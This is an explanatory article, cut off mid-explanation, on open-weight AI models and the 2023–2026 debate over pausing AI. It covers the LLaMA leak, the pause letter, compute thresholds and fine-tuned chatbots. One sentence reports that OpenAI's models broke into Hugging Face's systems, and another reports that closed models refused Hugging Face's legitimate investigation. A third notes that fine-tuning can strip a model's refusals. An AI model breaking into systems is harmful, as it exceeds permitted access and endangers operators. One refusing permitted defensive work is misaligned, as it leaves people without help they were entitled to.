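# Open-weight AI releases in the debate over pausing AI, 2023 to 2026

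## What open-weight release means and what a pause would have to stop

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced. A pause is a temporary halt to training models above a stated level of capability or computing power, usually called a moratorium when governments impose it. In March 2023, copies of Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet, and an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Since then, opponents of a pause have cited downloadable models as proof that it comes too late, while supporters have cited them as a reason to hurry. Whether either side is right depends on what can no longer be controlled after a release and which activity a given proposal would stop.

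### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and a very long list of numbers, called weights, determines what that output is. During training, computers process enormous quantities of text, cut into fragments called tokens, and gradually adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. The model's architecture, the training procedure and the type of data also affect performance, according to *Background*, a chapter of the 2024 report on open models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). But someone who has the weights, the architecture and a program to run them has a working model.

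The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence by an international group of experts, sets out seven levels of access to AI models. At the lowest level, outsiders cannot use the model. At the levels above that, they can use it through a chat application or an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. Anthropic's Claude 4 is an example. Models at these levels are "closed". Higher up, anyone can download the model's weights, as with Meta's Llama 4. At the highest level, the developer also publishes the data and code and puts no limits on use.

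Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires much more than downloadable weights in version 1.0 of its definition for AI. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. They must also get the complete code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. James Landay, a director of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls weights released without the rest "open distribution" in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026).

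Landay's complaint is about science, but the distinction also matters for a pause. A person needs only the weights to run or alter a model, but a rival needs data, code, know-how and many chips to train its successor from scratch. An open-weight release supplies few of these.

### After the weights are public

Developers usually publish an open-weight model by uploading its files to a site such as Hugging Face, a large public library of models. Others can then copy and share the files. Mistral AI, a French company, released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a protocol in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. NTIA notes that BitTorrent is designed to avoid control by any one party. A site can delist a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a real barrier for casual users, but motivated users can still find someone who kept a copy.

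*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can withdraw them after release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes weights itself. The admission is more credible because Z.AI has an interest in open release.

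Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it on their own machine or on rented servers without the developer knowing how they use it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to the strongest systems, lists the powers a company has when it hosts its own model, including monitoring usage, cutting off abusive customers, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. Many publishers attach licences that forbid certain uses, but NTIA notes that such terms can be hard to enforce, and a developer who cannot see how a model is used will rarely detect a breach. A licence may still restrain a large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it does little to restrain an anonymous user.

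Governments face the same difficulty. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider of an open-weight model can take down its own files but not copies held by others. In contrast, a US export-control order in 2026 forced Anthropic to take two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline, according to Stanford HAI. Landay reads that episode as a warning about dependence on a few closed providers, which is fair, but it also shows that the provider of a closed model can shut it down.

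Anyone who holds the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, to fit it to a task or make it more useful in general. A hospital can use it to improve medical note-taking, and someone else can use it to remove the model's refusals to help with an attack. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on ordinary data can accidentally weaken safeguards. Distillation is a separate technique in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. It requires only the outputs, so closed models can be distilled too, though their hosts can at least watch for suspicious traffic.

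In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face wanted AI help with the investigation. The closed models it tried first refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from Z.ai, in a version that the American chipmaker Nvidia had compressed to run faster. Hugging Face didn't need Z.ai's permission for this work, and Z.ai couldn't block it. The same freedom would help an attacker.

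The largest open models need expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect mostly well-resourced actors to misuse them. This barrier tends to fall with time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of the most capable models of the moment within a year or less. Developers also have some control before release. Filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although it may also remove some useful abilities.

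### How to measure a training run

A halt to training "above a threshold" needs a unit. The usual one is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A rule of thumb gives it:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the compute, N the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

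Take an invented model with 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (10 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP

An example in the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives figures for converting this compute into machine time. It assumes an H100, a common AI chip, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. On those assumptions, the hypothetical run takes about 67,000 chip-hours, or just under three days on 1,000 chips. Fine-tuning the same model on 200 million tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-thousandth as much, which one chip can complete in less than seven hours. An inspector might notice the original training run, but nobody is going to notice the fine-tuning.

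The formula is an approximation for "dense" models, in which every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of them, so N should include only those.

Which developers a threshold covers also depends on what compute the regulator counts. The Commission includes the compute that went into existing weights when a developer builds on them, but it leaves out the compute that trained the teacher when a developer distils a model. The count can therefore greatly understate the compute behind a distilled model's knowledge. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that, as a rough guide, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tuning run above used less than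 one three-thousandth of that amount.

### Four proposals that go by one name

People who argue about "a pause" often have different measures in mind.

A training halt forbids new training runs above a threshold, and it applies to laboratories and data centres. It does not affect a published model, whose training is over, and it permits nearly all fine-tuning of that model. It would stop the developer from training the larger model planned for next year, whether or not the developer means to publish it.

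A ban on releasing weights would not restrict training. Laboratories could keep building stronger systems as fast as before if they kept them closed, though rivals who rely on published models might slow down. NTIA considered restrictions of this kind in 2024, and its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the US government against them. Any such restriction comes too late for models already released, and NTIA pointed out that it works best on models not yet widely available.

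Restrictions on use are the only measure aimed at copies that already exist. A government might forbid companies to build on a certain model, or order cloud providers not to host it. Such a rule would legally apply to a model that has already been published, but how far it works in practice depends on the model's size and who is using it. NTIA expects large, heavily used models to run mostly in commercial data centres, whose operators can be given legal orders. A bank would comply with the rule, but a hobbyist running a small model on a laptop could ignore it, probably indefinitely.

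Pacing is the 2026 term for deliberately limiting how fast the frontier advances, without necessarily stopping it. Laboratories might, for instance, agree to wait a fixed time between model generations. Pacing also wouldn't affect models that are already published, because it applies only to future ones. Open-weight developers who stay outside the agreement are a more serious problem. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones, so a slower frontier could give these developers time to catch up.

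The objection that "the weights are already out there" is strong against a plan to control those weights but weak against a plan to stop larger training runs, unless someone explains why the existing model defeats the purpose of stopping.

### Three questions inside "feasible"

Critics who call a pause infeasible may mean that nobody could enforce it, that it would not achieve its purpose even if everyone obeyed, or that those who must comply would never accept it. The sections below consider these three questions separately for each episode, because a release can change the answer to one without changing the others.

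Suppose every government with large data centres agrees to halt training above 10²⁶ FLOP for a year. They want to keep criminals from using AI to find flaws in hospital software while hospitals make repairs, and they believe smaller models can't find these flaws. A month later, a developer publishes a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP that can. The halt no longer achieves its purpose, even if the laboratories under it are still willing to wait out the year. It is as enforceable as before, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP still occupies 20,000 of the chips described above for nearly four months, and inspectors can still look for it.

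A halt could instead be meant to prevent the training of anything stronger than the best existing system. The same release would not defeat that purpose. But if the free model took customers from the laboratories under the halt, and those laboratories pressed their governments for permission to train something better, the halt could lose acceptance even though it would still be enforceable and serve its purpose.

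A release can also weaken enforcement. If the published model had used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a violator could start from its weights and reach the 10²⁶ threshold with another 10²⁵. Inspectors would have to detect a run one-tenth the size of one that started from scratch.

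## The LLaMA leak and the pause letter of March 2023

### From an access form to 4chan

In late February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft let outsiders use their newest models only through a website or an API. Meta offered the weights themselves, but only to researchers whose applications it approved. It argued that few researchers had the resources to train and run large models, and that this slowed work on faults such as bias and misinformation.

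The approval process seems to have been loose. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, *Import AI 319* (2023), that Meta had sent the weights to seemingly anyone with an American university email address. At the end of February he had offered to bet $100 that the weights would appear on a file-sharing service within six months, and they did so in about a week.

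On 3 March, someone on the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent file that let people download LLaMA, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) dates the first post to the evening before. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. Someone also asked Meta to add the torrent link to its code page, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. No major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public before, according to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

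Meta admitted only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that the company would continue its open research.

### Alarm and calm

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called the release a terrible idea. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Meta had ended up in the worst possible position. He told CyberScoop that the general public still had little access to LLaMA, but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

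Clark worried more about governance than spam. Nobody knows everything a new model can do, so each widely distributed model gives someone another chance to discover a dangerous ability. He wrote that people who worry about this tend to look for ways to control both the models and the computers that train them. Meta had shortened the time between a frontier capability's development and its spread to places nobody governs. Clark added that he was not saying this was necessarily bad, and he expected people to do a lot of good science with LLaMA.

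Two Princeton computer scientists, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), responded calmly to the leak in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. Slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been public for years, and apart from one research study, they knew of no documented case in which someone had used one to harm people. They did not count students who cheat on essays, because those students want to save time rather than harm anyone. They argued that text is already easy to produce, and that the harder tasks are getting people to believe propaganda and finding the few who will fall for a scam. They later added a note that fieldwork in Nigeria contradicted a paper they had cited in support, on how scammers choose their victims. They also proposed a test: if reports of malicious use remained absent over the next few months, people should rethink the risk.

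LLaMA was also awkward to use. Nobody had fine-tuned it for conversation, and Stella Biderman, who directs the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. But the smaller 13-billion-parameter version could run on one A100, a data-centre chip that anyone could rent for a few dollars an hour, and before the end of March somebody had LLaMA running on a laptop.

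The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* took a more fatalistic view. It argued that once a technology exists, it will get out, whatever companies promise about responsible deployment. Opponents of a pause would soon make a similar argument about AI as a whole. The LLaMA leak is weak evidence for this argument because Meta had given copies to many outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan put the number of people with access in the thousands, so at least one of them was very likely to share the files. Unlike Meta, OpenAI had kept the weights of GPT-3 to itself since 2020, and they had not leaked publicly.

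### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, dated its open letter 22 March 2023 and released it a week later. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. A few of the early signatures were fakes added by pranksters.

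The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols for outside auditors to enforce. The letter explicitly did not call for a halt to AI development in general, and it encouraged laboratories to keep making existing systems more accurate and reliable.

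Two days after the letter's release, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that the pause would not affect the use of systems already on the market, and that it concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train anything larger than GPT-4. Although the letter addresses every laboratory, in practice its request applied to only a handful, and a university group fine-tuning LLaMA could have signed it and continued its work.

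The letter did not define "more powerful" than GPT-4. In its FAQs, the institute referred to models "larger" than GPT-4, then suggested that total training compute was a good proxy for power, so a pause might apply to training runs above "some threshold", which it did not specify. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training compute, so no other laboratory could have known exactly where the limit lay. Size was also a poor guide to power. Meta claimed that its 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on many tests.

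The pause also had to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". The signatories did not define these words. "Public" presumably meant that the laboratories would announce their commitment, since the institute wrote in the FAQs that it hoped a public promise by all of them would relieve the pressure to compete. "Verifiable" is harder to interpret, because the letter does not name an inspector or describe what a laboratory would have to show one. The closest it comes to a method is including "oversight and tracking" of capable systems and large pools of computing power in a list of institutions that governments should build. Verifying the pause would require that tracking from the first day, but the signatories wanted governments to build it during the pause.

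This gap was serious but perhaps not fatal, because inspectors with access to a few companies' data centres could have looked for a training run larger than GPT-4's. Without that access, the other laboratories would have had to take OpenAI's word.

The letter barely addresses the publication of weights. Its only reference to weights leaving a company is a mention of watermarking systems that could help "track model leaks". It does not object to developers publishing models on purpose. If OpenAI had published GPT-4's weights the next day and trained nothing larger for six months, it would have fully complied with the pause. This may explain why Emad Mostaque could sign. He ran Stability AI, which had helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion and had published its weights. He wanted the race to larger systems to stop, and the letter did not require him to close the models he already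 had.

### LLaMA measured against the threshold

Training compute shows how far LLaMA was from anything the pause would have stopped. Clark gave the training data as more than 1 trillion tokens, and Meta's figure for the largest model is 1.4 trillion. The rule of thumb for training compute then gives:

6 × (65 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The only figure for GPT-4's training compute is an outside estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, who put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 37 times LLaMA's. The institute used his estimate in a chart that puts GPT-4's compute at 7,000% more than GPT-3's, or 71 times as much. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, which works out to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the chart implies 2.2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Both figures come from Cottier, so the match does not independently confirm his estimate, but it shows which number the institute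 had in mind. The conclusion holds even if he overestimated GPT-4's compute fivefold, because LLaMA would still have used less than a seventh as much.

The pause would therefore not have covered LLaMA or the chatbots that people soon built by fine-tuning it, such as Stanford's Alpaca. Bringing the 65-billion-parameter model up to GPT-4's level of compute would have meant training it on about 50 trillion more tokens, roughly 36 times the data Meta had used, which was impractical for anyone with a leaked copy and a rented chip.

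Another worry was that open developers would catch up while the leading laboratories paused. The institute answered in the FAQs that six months was too short for that, and the evidence available at the time supports this answer. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, 23 months passed between the publication of GPT-3 and the release of an equally good open model, Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022. Clark thought OPT was not very good. If he was right, the first open-weight model to match GPT-3 was LLaMA, after 33 months. Either delay is several times longer than the proposed pause. But the signatories had asked for "at least" six months, and a longer pause would have given open developers more time to catch up.

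LLaMA was a bigger problem for the idea of a fixed compute threshold. If the 13-billion-parameter model also saw about a trillion tokens, its training took roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of what GPT-3 had needed less than three years earlier. Benchmark results often overstate a model's ability, so the true gain may be smaller. Still, a fixed limit on compute permits more capable models each year as training methods improve, and a government would have to keep lowering it to hold capability constant. This would have been true even without the leak, because Meta had published a paper on how it trained the models.

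### How advocates of control used the leak

People soon cited the leak in arguments for slowing AI development. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*, a column supporting the letter, lists the leak and the laptop version of LLaMA as danger signs, along with a fake photograph of the Pope in a puffer coat. The columnist asked whether models as big as GPT-4 should be allowed to run on laptops. The question is fair, but a halt to larger training runs does not address it.

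Two weeks after the letter's release, the Future of Life Institute made more careful use of the leak in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The fifth of the paper's seven recommendations to governments concerns leaks. The institute cited LLaMA as proof that companies may lack the incentives or the security to protect their models, and noted that Meta still didn't know who had leaked it. It proposed mandatory watermarking, which means hiding an identifying mark in a model. A developer can write the mark directly into the weights, or train the model to respond in a distinctive way to certain secret inputs. If each approved researcher receives a copy with a different mark, the company can trace a leaked copy to the person who shared it and take them to court.

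Watermarking might well have deterred whoever leaked LLaMA, who had presumably applied under a real name, but it is irrelevant when a company publishes its weights deliberately. The institute's diagnosis of weak cyberdefence was also slightly off, since nobody seems to have broken into Meta, which had given the files to people it barely knew.

The paper's second recommendation deals separately with training limits. Governments should monitor the use of compute in data centres, and laboratories should have to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of it. Sellers of chips and cloud computing should check their customers' identities, and chips should contain software that alerts regulators to large unauthorised runs. This is much closer to a method of verification than anything in the letter. The institute conceded that governments might not manage all of it in six months, but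 argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while they tried. That was true of frontier models, but not of the less capable LLaMA, which people were improving every week.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on 29 March 2023, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Under his proposal, governments would cap the compute anyone could use for training and lower the cap as algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every AI chip sold and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

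His falling cap deals with the weakness that LLaMA's efficiency exposed in a fixed cap, but it would become harder to enforce as it fell. If the cap began at GPT-4's level and efficiency continued to improve fourfold every three years or so, the cap would reach the compute of LLaMA-65B in seven or eight years. Many more companies and universities could then afford the forbidden runs, and inspectors would have to watch all of them.

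In June, Blumenthal and Hawley (2023), the Democratic chair and senior Republican of a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They asked how the company had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, how many researchers it had approved, and what it had done to prevent a leak. They also asked whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API or a "sandbox", a restricted environment on Meta's own machines, and whether it had a policy of withholding models above a certain capability or size. They complained that open models, once released, "will always be available to bad actors", but they did not propose a pause or any other limit on training.

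Kapoor and Narayanan had said that the next few months would be a test, and the senators' letter gives a rough indication of the early results. The only misuse of LLaMA it documents is automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers until its makers took it down. Its examples of malware, phishing and fraud involve ChatGPT, a closed model. Its strongest example of harm from an open model is Stable Diffusion, which people had used to make pornographic fakes of real women. The two senators had every reason to look for widespread crime involving LLaMA, but they had not found it. This doesn't settle the matter, because three months is a short time and criminals don't report their methods.

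VentureBeat, a technology news site, collected replies from the open-source side. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, pointed out that an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates government had since released a better model with 40 billion parameters, so withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. William Falcon, a software executive, asked what Washington could do about that: "Tell the UAE they can’t make the model public?" This is a good objection to an American rule on releases, but a much weaker one to the pause, which would have required the Emirates only to refrain from training something larger than GPT-4.

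### Enforcement, purpose and acceptance after the leak

The leak barely affected whether anyone could enforce a pause. Training LLaMA took less than 3% of the compute needed for a run the size of GPT-4's, so a violator who started from its weights would still have had to do nearly all the training. That would take 10,000 H100 chips almost seven weeks, on the assumptions used earlier. A leak of GPT-4 itself would have mattered much more to a pause. The LLaMA leak did show that an access form is a poor way to keep weights private, but that is a problem for rules about release, not for a pause.

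The leak had more to do with whether a pause would achieve its purpose. The letter's signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and whether people should build "nonhuman minds" that might replace them. Under a pause on systems beyond GPT-4, people could still use LLaMA to write propaganda on a rented chip. On this point the leak was a real argument against the letter, or at least against expecting much from it, although Kapoor and Narayanan would say that the cost of writing propaganda was never what limited it. But a halt to larger systems would have served as well against minds that escape human control after the leak on 3 March as before it, since nobody claimed that a 65-billion-parameter model which needed fine-tuning to hold a conversation was such a mind.

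The pause failed because the laboratories did not accept it. On 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had intensified. LLaMA may have added a little to that competition, but it was a raw research model. The institute had also described the laboratories as racing one another before anyone could tell how the leak would affect the market.

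## The letter's critics and the claim that AI had already spread too far

No laboratory paused after the open letter of March 2023, and several well-known people argued that none should. By 11 April, the opponents included Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to ‘Pause’ on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023). The critics agreed on little else. Some wanted more AI research under public control, and others thought that machines with human-level intelligence were decades away. A separate argument held that AI had already spread too far to contain. It drew on what people did with Meta's LLaMA model in the weeks after it leaked.

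### LAION's petition to speed up in public

LAION, a German association, had compiled a dataset that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. On 29 March, the day the letter calling for a pause came out, LAION published *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The petition asked the EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to build a publicly funded research facility modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Democratic institutions would oversee the facility, which would have at least 100,000 of the best AI chips. Researchers there would work on models like GPT-4, publish them and provide access to the training data.

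Schuhmann and colleagues first argued that universities, governments and whole countries were coming to rely on a few companies that disclosed little about their systems. An outsider with only API access cannot find out what a model learned from its data, so independent safety research suffers. The group thought a slowdown would make this worse, because companies and states would continue "in the dark" while public researchers lost the ability to examine advanced systems.

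Open Future's *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) presented the petition as an alternative to the moratorium. This is a good argument against a pause that nobody verifies, and the letter's signatories had said very little about verification. But the pause would barely have restricted public researchers, since hardly any of them could train a model larger than GPT-4.

The petition also does not support the claim that AI had spread too far. LAION's complaint was that it had not spread far enough.

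The two plans could have coexisted for a while, because no government could have built the facility within the six months of the pause. Once running, it could easily have broken such a pause, since 100,000 H100 chips would match GPT-4's estimated training compute in under five days on the assumptions used earlier. The plans would have conflicted later, when researchers had to decide what to publish. Schuhmann and colleagues wanted "high-risk developments" to take place in laboratories with graded security levels, like those for dangerous microbes. They accepted containment for some research but did not explain how anyone would decide that a finished model was too dangerous to release.

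The petition attracted 3,627 signatures, according to openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023). Analytics India Magazine gave its target as 10,000. The pause letter attracted several times as many signatures as the petition did.

### LeCun and Ng on products, research and delay

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, argued against the pause on 7 April 2023 in an online talk called *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea*. Thousands of people watched it, according to VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call*.

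LeCun had no doubt that machines would eventually match human intelligence, probably within a few decades. But he thought that systems trained almost entirely on text had a very superficial understanding of the world. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet nobody had built a car that could drive itself everywhere. He considered it premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe before someone had at least a plausible design for it. In the edited transcript, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he asks how anyone could "design seatbelts for a car if the car doesn't exist".

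He wanted governments to regulate products, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but not research. He thought companies should stop deploying a product if it caused real harm in a small trial. Ng added that a better model than GPT-4 would help people in education and health care, so a delay would also do harm. If human-level AI was 30 or 50 years away, he did not see how a six-month pause would improve safety.

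The distinction between products and research does not clearly count against the letter, though. LeCun said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, and that whether to stop product development was "a question". The pause would have affected only training runs of that kind. Ng's point about time is also weaker than it sounds, because a delay too short to help safety over 50 years would also do little to set medicine back over that period. He could answer that the medical benefits are near and fairly certain, while the gain in safety is remote. The following week, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, he stressed that ChatGPT was already benefiting hundreds of millions of people.

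Ng also called the pause impossible to implement, because competing companies and countries would not agree to it. The laboratories' behaviour showed that he was right about this. He did not claim that inspectors would fail to find a large training run. He thought a pause imposed by law would be even worse, and called it "terrible innovation policy".

Open models hardly came up in the discussion. When an audience member asked whether a few rich companies would end up owning the most advanced systems, Ng praised Meta's release of LLaMA as a sign of healthy competition, and LeCun predicted that useful models would soon run on phones. Neither cited LLaMA as proof that a pause would fail.

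LLaMA weakened one of the critics' arguments. Ng contrasted AI with engineered viruses, which nobody can recall after an escape, and said governments can make companies "shut down their servers" if an AI system causes harm. That was true of GPT-4 but not of LLaMA, which people had already been running on their own laptops for about four weeks. Ng's reassurance applies only to models whose weights companies keep private. If regulators cannot withdraw a model after it causes harm, they have more reason to be careful before anyone trains or releases it.

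### Kapoor and Narayanan against containment

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientists who had reacted calmly to the LLaMA leak, responded to the letter the day it appeared with *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They agreed with the signatories that misinformation, harm to workers and safety were among the main risks of AI, but thought the letter described speculative versions of these risks and ignored the ones already hurting people.

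These critics worried less about propaganda than about people trusting chatbots' wrong answers. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice, and later found errors in 41 of them. Companies had built image generators from artists' work without paying the artists. Attackers might soon trick AI assistants into revealing their owners' personal data. Halting work on models stronger than GPT-4 would fix none of these problems, because they don't require a stronger model.

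This is a strong argument about priorities, but it doesn't rule out dangers from future models, and a government could in principle both pause large training runs and protect artists. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that political attention is scarce and that a dramatic measure like a moratorium uses it up.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that the letter helped the companies it was meant to restrain. In their view, exaggerated accounts of what AI can do advertise the companies' products, and fear of misuse gives companies an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI had cited the risk of misuse as a reason for disclosing almost nothing about how it made GPT-4. The letter did not ask anyone to keep weights private, but two weeks later the Future of Life Institute recommended measures to prevent model leaks, so the two critics had some reason to expect pressure for that too.

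Only their last objection relies on open models. The signatories had compared AI with human cloning and other technologies that societies have held back. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, that the cost was falling quickly, and that many people already knew how to build them. They called containing such models "a non-starter". A compressed version of LLaMA, which they put in the same class as GPT-3, took up 4 gigabytes and ran on a 2020 MacBook Air.

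They were right about such models, but the letter concerned models larger than GPT-4, which no one could run, let alone train, on a MacBook. To extend their argument to these larger models, they added that new capabilities now came mainly from connecting models to other software, not from making models bigger. If so, a limit on training would leave most progress unaffected, even if everyone obeyed it. Events that spring seemed to support them.

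### Alpaca, llama.cpp and Vicuna

Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp on 10 March, a week after the leak. In his notes to *llama.cpp* (2023), he wrote that he had put the program together in an evening and had no idea whether it worked correctly. It used 4-bit quantization to let people run LLaMA on a laptop's ordinary processor. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes. Rounding each weight to one of 16 possible values cuts it to 4 bits and the whole model to about 3.5 gigabytes, plus some overhead. The rounding makes the model slightly less accurate.

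The software developer Simon Willison ran a 4-gigabyte version of LLaMA on his MacBook in March 2023. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, he compared LLaMA's release to that of Stable Diffusion, which thousands of people had modified and built on once they could run it at home. By 14 March, he noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, somebody had LLaMA producing a token per second on an old Pixel 5 phone.

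LLaMA had learned only to continue a piece of text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how to fix this cheaply. The Stanford team started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written. They gave these as examples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 family, which generated 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on the results, which took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

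The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Taori and colleagues were surprised, and warned that the test was small and not very varied. They also reported that Alpaca often made things up. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city lost that status in 1974. They later took down their public demonstration because of its cost and the weakness of its content filters.

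Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a far stricter halt than the letter's signatories did, thought people had not realised "what a big deal" this was, according to a comment in a LessWrong discussion titled *Alpaca*.

On 30 March, researchers from several universities announced a stronger chatbot, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training took a day on eight A100s and cost around $300. Vicuna became famous for the claim that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

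That figure came from scores given by GPT-4. The Vicuna team wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help, ten in each of eight categories, and asked GPT-4 to score pairs of answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers about coding and mathematics. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because an answer that scores seven is not necessarily seven-eighths as useful as one that scores eight.

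### "We Have No Moat"

A Google researcher drew a much bolder conclusion from these projects in an internal memo, arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", business slang for an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Someone shared the memo anonymously on a public chat server, and the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May 2023 as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad, who did not name the researcher, had verified that the memo was genuine but said they disagreed with it.

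The argument begins with the leak, which gave outsiders their first really capable base model. They could then improve it cheaply thanks to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model keeps its weights in large tables. Suppose that one table, W, has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. With LoRA, one leaves W alone and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin tables:

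W′ = W + B × A

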